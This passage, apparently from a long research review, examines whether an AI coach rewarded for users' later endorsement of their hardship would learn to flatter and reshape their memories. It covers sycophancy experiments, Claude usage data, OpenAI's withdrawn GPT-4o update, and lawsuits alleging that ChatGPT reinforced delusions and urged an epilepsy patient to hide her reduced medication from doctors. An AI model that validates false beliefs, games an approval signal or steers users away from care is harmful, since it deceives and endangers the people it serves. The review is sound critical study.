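A direct test of the coach's reward would need a safe hardship, measurable growth, and an AI that talks to people throughout. A demanding twelve-week language course would meet these requirements. Learners would put up with tedious drills and early starts, and independent examiners would test them before and after the course. At the end, someone who had not worked with the AI tutor would ask everyone, including dropouts, whether the hard parts had been worth it.

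The researchers could train one tutor on the learners' endorsements and another on their exam gains, and leave a third unchanged. They would assign learners to the tutors at random. Each learner would give only one answer in twelve weeks, so training would take several rounds of the course. The researchers would probably do a trial run with simulated learners first. Detecting a rise in endorsement from 70 to 80 per cent in the final round would take about 300 learners per tutor.

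The concern would be justified if endorsement rose from round to round without a matching rise in exam gains. The gap in endorsement rates between learners who improved and learners who didn't would also shrink, as in the example of the 100 hardships. If endorsement and gains rose together, and improvement still made learners much more likely to endorse the course, the coach's question would be a better training signal than the formal models suggest.

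Two additions would help explain the result. Some learners could have a tutor that sets exercises but never discusses how the course is going, which would separate the effect of a tutor's stories about the course from the effect of harder work. Others could be assigned, again at random, to a gentler timetable. If they learned just as much, the extra hardship was unnecessary on average, whatever the other learners said about it.

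Tedious drills are still much milder than training on a fracture, and no ethics committee should let an AI with a stake in the answer decide whether an injured person may stop. But the researchers could study that decision safely by recording the tutor's draft reply whenever a learner asked to ease off, and having a person answer instead.

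## Experiments with people: how validating chatbots change judgement and trust

Most of the training experiments used simulated users, and real people might resist more. If the runner noticed that her coach always took her side, she might trust it less. Several randomised experiments in 2025 and 2026 tested how people respond to chatbots that validate or befriend them, though none involved a year of suffering.

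### How often models take the user's side

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models approve of what users have done or plan to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for personal advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a former supervisor's signature. Another language model marked whether each reply explicitly approved of the action, explicitly disapproved, or did neither. The approval rate is the share of approving replies among those that explicitly approved or disapproved.

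People answering the requests for advice had an approval rate of 39 per cent. The models' average was 48 per cent higher, which seems to mean percentage points. The models also sided with 51 per cent of the Reddit posters and approved of the harmful actions 47 per cent of the time.

That last figure is easy to misread because it leaves out replies that took no side, which were most of the replies about harmful actions. For the median model, it covers only 1,432 replies, and 47 per cent of those would be about 10 per cent of all the statements. The Reddit result is harder to dismiss, although it assumes that the forum's readers judged well. Cheng and colleagues found similar results when they used online workers' judgements instead.

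### Three experiments on conflicts

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being in a conflict like those on the forum, where readers had found the poster at fault but GPT-4o had not. They then read a reply that either validated or criticised their actions. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a validating or a critical model for eight rounds. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) say they asked for ambiguous, fairly minor conflicts to limit distress and leave room for people to change their minds.

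People then rated how far they had been in the right, how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, and what they thought of the adviser. The table shows the estimated effect of validation compared with criticism, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Outcome | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
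| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the replies | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

The effects on judgement were smaller but still substantial in the live chats, where people knew the whole history of the conflict. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50 per cent after validation.

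In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and this made no significant difference to how validation affected people's judgement. In another, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants trusted the reply more when they thought it came from a person, but validation influenced them about as much when they thought it came from an AI. Making the runner's coach sound less warm, or telling her that it is a machine, would therefore probably not protect her.

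### Why ratings missed the problem

In all three experiments, the validating version left people surer of themselves and less willing to make amends, and it also got better ratings. A company that compared the two versions by perceived quality, trust or intention to return would have chosen the validating one every time, and surveying more users would only have made it more confident in that choice.

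This probably happens because people rate advice using the same judgement that the advice has just changed. Someone who now believes she was right will think well of a chatbot that told her so. Participants often described validating models as "objective" or "fair", and validation had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as more objective. Similarly, if the runner came to believe by December that the fracture had made her patient, she would think the coach that told her so was perceptive.

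The evidence that judgement got worse is strongest for the imagined conflicts, because readers had already found those posters at fault. Nobody had judged the real conflicts independently. Some people who discussed them may have been in the right, in which case validation improved their judgement.

A smaller study suggests that ratings can differ even when outcomes don't. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) used instructions to create an "objective" version and two sycophantic versions of GPT-5.4-mini, and compared them with an ordinary version that had no special instructions. On a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 82 per cent of the time, the ordinary one 60 per cent and the most sycophantic one 9 per cent. But when 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated the objective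 one lowest for respect and satisfaction. Its average respect rating was 3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version.

The version people talked to did not significantly affect how often they changed their opinions. In a separate experiment, 198 people revised emails with the chatbots' feedback, and an AI grader rated the final emails about equally good whichever version they used. Naveed and Fain found no clear harm from sycophancy, but found that people's ratings were a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy.

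Neither sycophantic version got significantly better ratings than the ordinary one, which already validated users often. Ratings may therefore discourage candour without rewarding ever more flattery. It isn't clear whether people disliked the objective version's disagreement or how it was expressed, since the instructions changed both.

### What happens next to a neutral chatbot

Cheng and colleagues compared validating replies with critical ones, so a one-point gap in how right people felt could mean that validation raised their confidence, that criticism lowered it, or some of both. They had tried neutral replies but found that people often took them as approval.

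In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared a validating chatbot with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. They made the neutral chatbot by adding a second step that removed validating language from its replies. After one conversation about a conflict, the validating chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a longer study, people who used a validating chatbot were more certain of their views than those who used one that challenged them, but not significantly more than those who used the neutral one.

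These results do not directly contradict Cheng and colleagues, because blame and perspective-taking are different from feeling in the right and wanting to repair a relationship. But they suggest that criticism may account for much of the gap. If so, a chatbot's failure to challenge users could matter as much as its praise. A coach that never mentions a gentler schedule might mislead the runner about as much as one that calls her fracture a gift, and a filter for flattery would not catch the omission.

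### Several weeks of agreement or friendliness

A single conversation is a poor guide to the effects of a year with a coach. In their longer study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a validating, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks. The researchers chose topics on which validation might do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

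People who used the validating chatbot found it more helpful and felt better afterwards than people who used the neutral one. They also felt more understood, and this feeling grew over the three weeks even though the chatbot stored nothing between conversations. By the end, they were almost as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family.

Ibrahim and colleagues found no matching benefits outside the conversations. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the validating one had no significant effect on intellectual humility, well-being or how understood people felt by others. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70), although they spent as much time with others. The effect is small, and the researchers had listed this outcome in advance as exploratory. It still fits the broader pattern that people's opinion of the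 chatbot was a poor guide to how the rest of their lives were going.

Another 500 participants had short conversations with all three unlabelled chatbots, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the validating one. Those participants tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. A company might therefore get a different answer by asking users which chatbot gives the most useful advice than by asking which they prefer.

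The appeal of a chatbot's friendliness may fade faster than the appeal of its agreement. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make its replies more or less relationship-seeking, for example by joking, simulating emotion or claiming personal experiences. Then 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points higher for engagement on a 100-point scale than the versions that avoided relationships. By the twentieth session, the gap was 4 points.

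Kirk and colleagues conclude that early preferences overstate long-term approval, which gives some support to the coach's designer's plan to ask people later. But attachment did not fade as enjoyment did. People who had used the relationship-seeking versions were sadder when conversations ended and more interested in future AI companionship, while a month of conversations had no detectable effect on their emotional or social health. A delayed question would pick up that attachment too, so after a year the runner might say yes partly because she is fond of her coach.

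### Advice that people had already followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) came closer to the coach's question by surveying people who had had time to act on a chatbot's advice. In their trial, 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes, most about a problem with their health, career or relationships and the rest about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 76 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but their well-being was no better than that of people who had talked about hobbies.

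The follow-up also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. Those who had followed it answered about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who had not, and the difference was the same for advice about hobbies. Followers in both groups also reported larger gains in well-being, so acting on almost any suggestion may do some good. Or people may think better of advice once they have acted on it. The trial can't separate these explanations because nobody was randomly assigned to follow the advice. The runner's answer is ambiguous in the same way, though the runner had committed far more than the people in the trial.

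Luettgau and colleagues did not vary how validating the chatbot was. They found no clear relationship between its overall level of sycophancy and whether people followed its advice, though they did find one for flattery in an exploratory analysis.

### Looking back on a breakup

No published randomised study appears to have tested whether a chatbot changes people's view that past suffering was worth it. The nearest trial, *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné, 2026), measured distress. Its chatbot asked people about a past breakup, looked for a painful belief such as "I'm not good enough", questioned the evidence for it and offered other interpretations. About half of the 254 adults used it once, and the others only completed surveys.

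Among participants who answered again a week later, distress had fallen by 9.2 points with the chatbot and 3.7 without it. After about a month, the reductions were 9.8 and 7.3 points, so those without it had largely caught up. A third of participants missed the one-week survey. The comparison also can't show whether questioning beliefs helped more than any other 20-minute conversation.

This is still useful evidence that an AI can help people reinterpret something painful without simply agreeing with them. Menzel and colleagues argue that a chatbot for this purpose has to challenge people's beliefs as well as listen. But less distress does not show that the new interpretation is true, or that the breakup led to growth. The chatbot was also instructed to end the session by helping people put into words what they had learned, which assumes they had learned something.

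A rubric in *What Users Cannot See* (2026) has a similar gap. It scores emotional support separately from users' preferences. Its scale for reinterpretation gives the lowest mark to replies that blindly agree with a rigid or negative view, and the highest to replies that skilfully guide the person to a different view. Plain flattery would score poorly, but a well-told story about what the fracture taught the runner could score highly even if it was inaccurate.

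### Blame, suffering and behaviour

Validation is sometimes what a person needs. Someone who keeps apologising to a partner who bullies her should probably feel more in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, but this would look like harm on the measures Cheng and colleagues used. The runner may likewise blame herself for a fracture that her coach's schedule caused, and accurate validation would mean telling her that the schedule caused it. A coach rewarded for endorsement has a reason to tell her instead that the injury was nobody's fault and made her stronger, because the accurate version might lead her to say that the year wasn't worth it.

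Quarrels also differ from suffering in who is harmed. Validation in a quarrel spares someone an awkward apology, and much of the harm falls on the other person. The runner's training harms the runner herself, and in April the pain in her shin is a reason to doubt a coach that says all is well. By December, though, she may only remember the pain. The live chats resemble her situation in December in one important way, since people were judging their own past and could not look up the answer. Eight rounds of conversation were enough to produce a one-point difference in their verdicts.

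Another objection is that the main experiments measured intentions, and people often don't do what they say they will. Luettgau and colleagues found that people who intended to follow the advice were more likely to report having done so, but they did not observe anyone's behaviour. This is a serious weakness in the evidence that validation damages relationships. It matters less for endorsement, which is something a person says. The coach can be rewarded for changing the runner's account of her year even if it doesn't change what she does.

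A larger gap is that Cheng and colleagues measured the effects only straight after the conversation. They did not test whether the effects would last even a week, the time between the runner's race and her answer.

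## Deployed systems: usage data, engagement and reported cases

A company that runs a chatbot can sometimes learn what happened after a conversation, because users come back and describe it, and some rate the replies. Its records also cover people who chose to bring real problems to an AI. The records are weaker evidence of causes than experiments are, because those people weren't randomly assigned to a chatbot. No company appears to have trained a product on users' endorsement of their own suffering, so the records can only show how quicker kinds of approval work in everyday use.

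### Three kinds of distortion

Sharma and colleagues searched their 1.5 million Claude conversations from eight days in December 2025 for three kinds of distortion. An AI can distort users' beliefs by confirming something false. It can distort their value judgements if they let it decide what is right or who is a good person. It can distort their actions if they hand over decisions that should reflect their own values, as when a user sends a partner a message exactly as the AI wrote it.

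A language model graded each relevant conversation from none to severe on all three. When people graded a test set, more than 95 per cent of the model's grades were within one level of theirs. The grades mostly measure potential, meaning the risk that a conversation will distort something. Doctors have the same kind of potential because patients depend on them for information and treatment. Usually no harm results.

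Severe potential for distortion was rare, and was most common for beliefs, at 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Personal matters carried much more risk than technical ones. There was at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and about 5 per cent of those about health and wellness, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

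An AI running coach would work in the riskier areas, but its worst habit, telling the runner that her fracture made her patient, might not count as severe. The severe grade for beliefs was meant for an AI that confirms delusions or makes up information. The coach's habit is closer to the moderate grade, which covers validating questionable beliefs. Sharma and colleagues also graded each conversation separately, so a story that a coach repeated gently for a year could look nearly harmless each time.

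The AI rarely invented the false belief. More often, the user proposed it, the AI validated it, and the user built on the answer and asked for more. In most of the conversations with at least moderate potential to distort beliefs, that potential increased as the conversation went on. If the runner's case went the same way, she might be the first to suggest that the fracture had a purpose, and the coach would only need to keep agreeing.

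### High ratings for harm that users did not notice

Some conversations contained signs that harm had happened, such as a user describing acting on a false belief or regretting sending a message that the AI had drafted. Sharma and colleagues compared these signs with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations rated between late 2024 and late 2025.

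| What the AI may have distorted | December conversations with signs of actual harm | Ratings where there was at least moderate potential | Ratings where harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.048% | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | None found | Above average | Well below average |
| Actions | 0.018% | Above average | Well below average |

The last column is the most informative about when endorsement fails. People who had apparently adopted false beliefs were still pleased with the conversation, and most kept those beliefs. People who regretted sending messages the AI had written were not pleased, and some said the message "wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

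Part of this contrast comes from the method. As Sharma and colleagues point out, the signs of distorted judgements and actions often included regret, and someone who regrets a conversation is unlikely to praise it. The signs of distorted beliefs did not require regret. So the figures show that approval can stay high when people haven't noticed they were harmed, but not that people are better judges of advice than of facts.

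The runner could make either kind of mistake. If the coach tells her to run on a sore shin and a scan later shows a fracture, she could easily regret following the advice, and her answer in December may then count against the coach. If the coach falsely tells her that the fracture taught her patience, no scan will contradict it, and her endorsement would count in the coach's favour.

This matters more once a company starts optimising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two versions of the coach each mislead 100 runners about whether their pain was necessary. Before the survey, 50 runners find out with the first version and 10 with the second. If those who find out say no and the rest say yes, the versions score 50 and 90 per cent. The company would choose the second version, which misled just as many people but kept more of them from finding out.

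The ratings also have limits. Each one covers a whole conversation, users chose whether to give one, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more candid reply. The study covers only one assistant, Claude, and two of its four authors worked for the company that makes it, though the findings were unfavorable to Claude.

Sharma and colleagues also found that distortion potential became more common in the rated conversations over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but the rise took several months, and the researchers don't attribute it to any model. Users may have become more willing to discuss private troubles, or different people may have started leaving ratings. If a company tracked endorsement, the rate could also change because different people had answered.

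### Whether a preference model corrects for this

Developers seldom train a model on raw thumbs-up data alone, so the bias in users' ratings might not reach the model. To test this, Sharma and colleagues used a preference model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They wrote 3,600 conversations that invited the AI to take over the user's judgement and kept the 360 that did so most reliably. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring reply from samples of different sizes.

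Using the preference model to pick from larger samples did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The model did not show the strong preference for such replies that users' ratings would suggest, which is somewhat reassuring. But it also did little to discourage them, so developers would need more than ordinary preference training to protect users.

The prompts were artificial, and the researchers chose them because they were likely to cause trouble. The grading model was also unreliable. It sometimes graded identical advice differently because one reply added a phrase such as "but you know best". An AI coach trained against such a grader could learn to keep pushing a runner as long as it ended each push with a reminder that the choice was the runner's.

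### The update that OpenAI withdrew

The April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows what can happen when a company gives users' approval more weight. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version of GPT-4o flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

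The update's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could have supported their concern. OpenAI went with the favourable results over the testers' concern and later called this the wrong decision. Its written rules already discouraged sycophancy.

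This is the best-documented case of a deployed product becoming more sycophantic after a change in how it used feedback. But the company added the thumbs-up signal along with more recent training data and changes to memory, so nobody outside the company could isolate the effect of training on approval.

Users also helped reveal the problem. OpenAI says it watched early usage and internal signals over the weekend, including user feedback. Gushing praise for ordinary questions is easy to notice and complain about. An AI coach that told each runner one believable story about her injury would give people much less to complain about, so the company might not be alerted to the problem.

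OpenAI's proposed remedy bears directly on the coach's question. In its first post about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a step from rewarding a thumbs-up towards rewarding endorsement. Delaying the feedback should help when people learn from the consequences, as when someone quits a job with the chatbot's encouragement and regrets it a month later. It would help less with the Claude users who acted on false beliefs and still held them.

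### Engagement and endorsement

OpenAI's trials of new models compare "usage patterns" as well as ratings. Engagement is what people do, and endorsement is what they say they think of it, so one can be high while the other is low. A runner might open her coach's app forty times a day because she is worried about her shin, and wish she had never installed it. Another might finish her marathon, be sincerely grateful and delete the app. A company would prefer the first runner if it optimised for engagement and the second if it optimised for endorsement.

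People's posts about chatbots also show the gap between engagement and satisfaction that led Facebook to add its "worth your time" survey. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum for ChatGPT users. One user with anxiety described asking ChatGPT for figures about illnesses. It supplied them without question and then offered to do more, which kept the user in a cycle of worry. Those conversations would look successful if measured by the number of messages, but the user thought the chatbot was terrible for mental health.

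Others on the forum suspected that ChatGPT ended its replies with offers of further help to keep them talking, but their posts can't confirm the company's motives. The researchers estimated that about 1.4 per cent of the discussion raised concerns about addiction. The figure is rough because they got it by searching for related words, and it describes people who were already discussing sycophancy.

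Sharma and colleagues found that compulsive use was common among Claude users who relied on it to a moderate or severe degree, and some were distressed at the thought of reaching their message limit. In the rated conversations, the riskiest topics tended to show more distortion potential in the months when they were more popular. People may have come back for the validation, but something else could have changed in the same months.

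Endorsement could therefore correct some of the faults of engagement, because it lets people say they wish they had used a product less, and this is a good reason to ask the coach's question. But a company can pursue both, and each may then reinforce the other. Suppose the runner tries to cancel in April and the coach replies that it would be sad to lose her after all they have been through. If she stays, the company has kept an unhappy customer who might say no in December. But the coach also has eight more months to change her mind, and by then she will have more effort to justify.

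Attachment could also connect the two. Claude users with a strong attachment to the AI most often treated it as a therapist, and many treated it as a romantic partner. Someone who thinks of an app in this way may find it hard to call a year with it a waste. If she says the year was worth it, she is also likely to pay for another, so the company benefits from both her endorsement and her payment.

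Lawyers suing OpenAI claim that ChatGPT's design already encourages this sort of dependence. Their petition, attached to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), lists its memory for intimate details, human-like manner, heightened sycophancy, insistence on continuing conversations and availability at all hours. The petition is one side's argument, and several of these features are also useful. For example, a coach that forgot the runner's fracture would be dangerous.

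### A crisis described as maturity

One of those suits contains the closest public example of an AI treating a person's suffering as growth. Darian DeCruise, a student, is suing OpenAI over his use of ChatGPT. *Lawsuit*, Farivar's (2026) report for Ars Technica, quotes his complaint, which alleges that ChatGPT convinced him that everything happening to him was part of a divine plan, told him he was not imagining it, and called it "spiritual maturity in motion".

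The complaint also says that ChatGPT never told him to seek medical help. He eventually saw a university therapist and spent a week in hospital, where doctors diagnosed bipolar disorder. He has since returned to his studies, but the complaint says he still suffers from depression because of ChatGPT.

If the allegation is true, the chatbot gave him a reason to see his symptoms as progress in the middle of a crisis, as the runner's coach might do with her fracture. Someone who believes his symptoms are progress has less reason to seek treatment, just as a runner who believes pain is making her stronger has less reason to stop.

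Nobody has reported that OpenAI asked DeCruise whether his crisis was worth it, or rewarded ChatGPT for a yes. Bipolar disorder might have led to a crisis without any chatbot. The few quoted lines don't show whether DeCruise or ChatGPT first mentioned a divine plan, though the full record of the conversations could.

The Claude data provides independent evidence that such conversations happen. In some of the severe cases, users claimed to be prophets or chosen ones, and the AI told them that their claims were true and that they weren't crazy, without recommending professional help. These cases make the allegation easier to believe, but they involve a different company's model and don't show what ChatGPT told DeCruise.

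### Users who later rejected what they had believed

Other plaintiffs now reject beliefs that, they say, ChatGPT encouraged:

- John Jacquez had managed a mental illness successfully for years, according to Dupré, in *Man Who Had Managed Mental Illness Effectively for Years*. He says that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions until he needed hospital treatment for psychosis. He now accuses the company of using his data "to capture me further".
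- Jacob Irwin, from Wisconsin, had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. Steakin (2025), in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*, reports his claim that the chatbot led to manic episodes and delusions that kept him in hospital for more than 60 days.
- Allan Brooks is a Canadian entrepreneur who began using ChatGPT for emails and other work in 2023. Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint* (2025), which his lawyers filed, says that it served him as a useful tool for nearly two years before the events he is suing over.

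Their accounts suggest that whether users say ChatGPT is good for them could depend on when they are asked. Jacquez would probably have said yes while he still believed what it told him. If Brooks had said yes during his first two years, he might have been right. A single survey would have missed something in both cases.

Lawsuits are also a biased sample for estimating how often people change their minds, because people who still believe what a chatbot told them have no reason to sue. In the Claude data, most users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs expressed no regret. The plaintiffs may therefore be unusual in having realized their beliefs were false, perhaps because weeks in hospital are much harder to explain away than minor pain.

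A later rejection deserves the same scrutiny as a later endorsement, though. These plaintiffs have money at stake, and lawyers have helped them tell their stories, much as a coach shaped the runner's endorsement. People who feel ashamed of what they believed may also exaggerate the chatbot's part in it. Chat logs and medical records are better evidence than later endorsements or rejections.

No court appears to have decided whether any of these allegations are true. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge granted a petition to coordinate eight suits, including those of Irwin and Brooks. Coordination lets one court manage the evidence and arguments that the cases share, and is not a judgment on who is right. The order also covered four suits added later, including those of DeCruise and Jacquez. OpenAI supported the petition, while the plaintiffs in two other suits opposed it. The judge paused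 all 12 cases until a trial judge could be appointed. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* reports that California's Judicial Council has since ordered the coordination and placed the cases in San Francisco.

IT-Online's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reported three more lawsuits in October, two of which allege that months of psychological manipulation by ChatGPT led to psychosis. Another concerns Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy who died after reducing her medication. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*, her parents allege that ChatGPT planned the reduction, urged her to hide it from her doctors and praised her for refusing a blood test. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model it has since discontinued. The allegations are contested, and OpenAI had not yet answered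 them in court when that report was published.

A survey of satisfied users may miss the worst outcomes, such as Wan's, because people who have died can't respond. If the allegation about the blood test is true, the chatbot also encouraged Wan to avoid the one measurement that could have shown her plan was failing. A coach rewarded for endorsement would have a similar reason to discourage the runner from getting a scan.

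### Users who say it helped

Many people value the kind of agreement at issue in these lawsuits. Noshin and colleagues found that Reddit users who were isolated or coping with trauma or poor mental health often sought affirming replies for emotional support. The researchers conclude that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake, and that designers should consider who is asking and why.

Those reports deserve some weight. A person with nobody to talk to is a good judge of whether a kind reply made her evening easier, and her relief is probably real. But she is reporting relief rather than growth, and she is approving of the chatbot, not of what she went through. We also can't tell from her post what a warm reply without the flattery would have done. In the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt better after talking to a validating chatbot than after talking to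 a neutral one, but their general well-being was no higher.

Some users on the forum warned of a harm that a lonely person might not notice. One described people who drift away from friends because ChatGPT keeps telling them that their chosen path is right and that the friends who object are the problem. If that happens, the user loses the people most likely to tell her that something is wrong, as a runner would if she stopped listening to her sister about the shin.

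Users can test for flattery, however. Some compared ChatGPT's answers with those of other chatbots, or asked the same question in different ways to see whether it contradicted itself. One person who relied on it for a start-up proposed deliberately weak ideas, and it supported them all. Another pretended to be somebody else. These tests work best when the user already knows the right answer, as the start-up founder did.

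The runner could try the last of them. She could describe her year to the coach as if it had been her sister's, ask whether her sister should have kept training in April, and compare the reply with the one she got about herself. A large difference would be a good reason to distrust the coach. If both replies praised the hard year, she still wouldn't know whether an easier year would have done as well.

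## Independent checks on whether hardship served growth

Finding out whether an easier year would have done as well requires comparing runners who had the hard year with similar runners who had an easier one. This comparison is the core of an outcome check, which tests for growth without relying on the person's endorsement or the AI's own account.

A youth programme that Richard Clark Cabot started in 1935 to prevent delinquency gives a good reason to want such a check. The organisers paired similar boys and randomly chose one of each pair to receive about five years of help. McCord (1978), in *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects*, traced more than 500 of the boys 30 years after the programme ended. About two thirds of the treated men she located felt it had improved their lives, according to NZ Skeptics' *Is Counselling Useful?* (1995), and most remembered their counsellors fondly.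 McCord also searched court, hospital and alcohol-treatment records for both groups. But the treated men had done worse than the untreated men on measures of crime, disease, death, occupational status and job satisfaction.

This was only one programme, and it offered boys help rather than hardship. The men may have been right that their counsellors were kind. But none of them could know how his life would have gone without a counsellor, and a survey of the treated men alone would have made the programme look like a success.

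### A check for the coach

In January, before the first session, the runner and an independent assessor would agree on what growth would mean for her. She might want to run further, become more patient and judge her own limits better. They would turn each goal into something another person could observe, such as whether she takes a rest day when her shin hurts. The coach should stay out of this conversation, because it could steer her towards goals it can easily persuade her she has reached.

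The assessor then takes a baseline, which might include a timed run, a frustrating task to test her patience, and a friend's answers about what she has done in the past month. Two baselines a few weeks apart would be better than one, because people often sign up for a programme at a low point and would probably recover somewhat without it.

Next, the assessor needs a comparison group with less hardship. The best way is to randomly assign volunteers to the hard schedule or to a gentler one that a sports physician also considers sensible. Both groups should have the same coach and about the same amount of conversation with it. Nobody could ethically assign a runner a fracture, so the check would test the schedule that made fractures more likely. Bereavement and illness are harder to study because nobody can assign them. An assessor could only compare people who seem alike, and might miss a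 difference that mattered.

People rating the runner's progress should not know which schedule she followed or what the coach told her. They should judge specific behaviour rather than rely on a general impression, which a good story can distort more easily. Her friends may have heard the coach's story from her, so their answers need corroboration.

The assessor repeats the measurements in December and again the following summer, preferably after the user has gone without the coach for a while, and counts a gain as growth only if it lasts.

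The results count suffering as a harm. A short weekly form, separate from the coach's app, can record pain, lost sleep and days of injury as they happen, because by December the coach may have changed how a runner remembers them. No formula can weigh a month of shin pain against a gain in patience, but runners can say in January how much pain they would accept for a given gain.

Finally, a stopping rule protects people during the check. A runner whose pain continues at rest might have to stop running until a clinician has examined her, however likely the coach thinks she is to be grateful in December. A second rule could end the hard schedule for everyone if the number of injuries passed a set limit. The coach must not be able to override either rule, and the runner can stop whenever she likes.

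### Six points against five

Suppose 80 per cent of runners on the hard schedule say the programme was worth it. Runners on this schedule gain an average of 6 points on a 100-point scale that combines the measures they agreed beforehand. A company could truthfully advertise both figures. But runners on the gentler schedule gain an average of 5 points, so the extra hardship can account for at most 1 of the 6 points.

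The gain from the hard schedule is at most 1 point because the schedules may have differed in other ways. For instance, the coach may have given struggling runners more encouragement. If the hard schedule also caused 12 stress fractures per 100 runners and the gentler one caused 4, then 100 runners on the hard schedule had eight more fractures and gained an average of at most 1 point each.

The 1-point difference is also an estimate. If individual gains have a standard deviation of 10 points and each schedule has 200 runners, the true difference could plausibly be between −1 and 3 points. The assessor would need about 1,570 runners on each schedule to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 1 point. A popular app could recruit that many, but a small company might not.

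Some runners could have needed the hardship even if the average doesn't show it. For example, a fifth of them might have gained 5 extra points from the hard schedule while the rest gained nothing extra. If the company could identify that fifth from the baseline, it could offer the hard schedule only to them. But no check can establish for certain whether a particular runner needed her hard year, because she lived through only one version of it. She can learn how people like her usually fared on each schedule.

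### What therapists notice

Psychotherapists have faced a similar problem for decades. Therapy can be painful before it helps, and therapists have good reasons to want to believe it helped. Lambert (2015), in *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, writes that clinicians tend to overestimate the benefits of their own therapy, and that "seeing the silver lining" makes them miss clients who don't improve or who get worse.

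Walfish, McAlister and colleagues asked 129 therapists in private practice to rank their skills against those of their peers (*An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers*, 2012). On average, the therapists placed themselves at the 80th percentile, and none placed themselves below the 50th. They thought, on average, that 77 per cent of their clients improved and under 4 per cent got worse. Almost half said that none got worse. In an earlier study of more than 6,000 patients in routine care, about a third improved and 8 per cent got worse.

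Walfish and colleagues did not measure how these therapists' own clients had fared, and only 26 per cent of the people they contacted replied. Parker and Waller later surveyed 195 clinicians and found a milder version of the same bias, though they warn that better clinicians may have been more willing to respond. Dandachi‐FitzGerald, Meijs and colleagues (2021), in *No self‐serving bias in therapists' evaluations of clients' premature treatment termination*, asked 91 therapists to explain why clients in written cases had dropped out. Overall, the therapists' explanations were no more self-serving when the clients were described as their own.

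Studies of clients who got worse are more useful for the coach, because they compare what therapists noticed with a measurement. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) used records from a university counselling centre where clients completed a symptom questionnaire before each session. They picked 70 sessions at which a client's score was significantly worse than at the start of therapy, then read the therapists' notes. Therapists had recorded the deterioration in only 15 of the notes (21 per cent). Even when a client's score had worsened since the previous session by more than twice the threshold for reliable change, therapists recorded it in only 13 of 41 notes.

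Some therapists may have noticed a decline without writing it down. But Hatfield and colleagues also asked practising psychologists how they could tell a client was getting worse, and only 4 of the 36 who gave usable answers mentioned a rating scale. Most relied on things like what clients told them or their own observations.

An AI coach also depends heavily on what the runner tells it. Therapists missed many declines even though they were trained to look for them and had no reward for being told that the suffering was worth it. A coach with that reward should not judge whether its runners are getting worse. But it could give every runner the same short questionnaire each week and pass the answers on, which busy therapists often fail to do.

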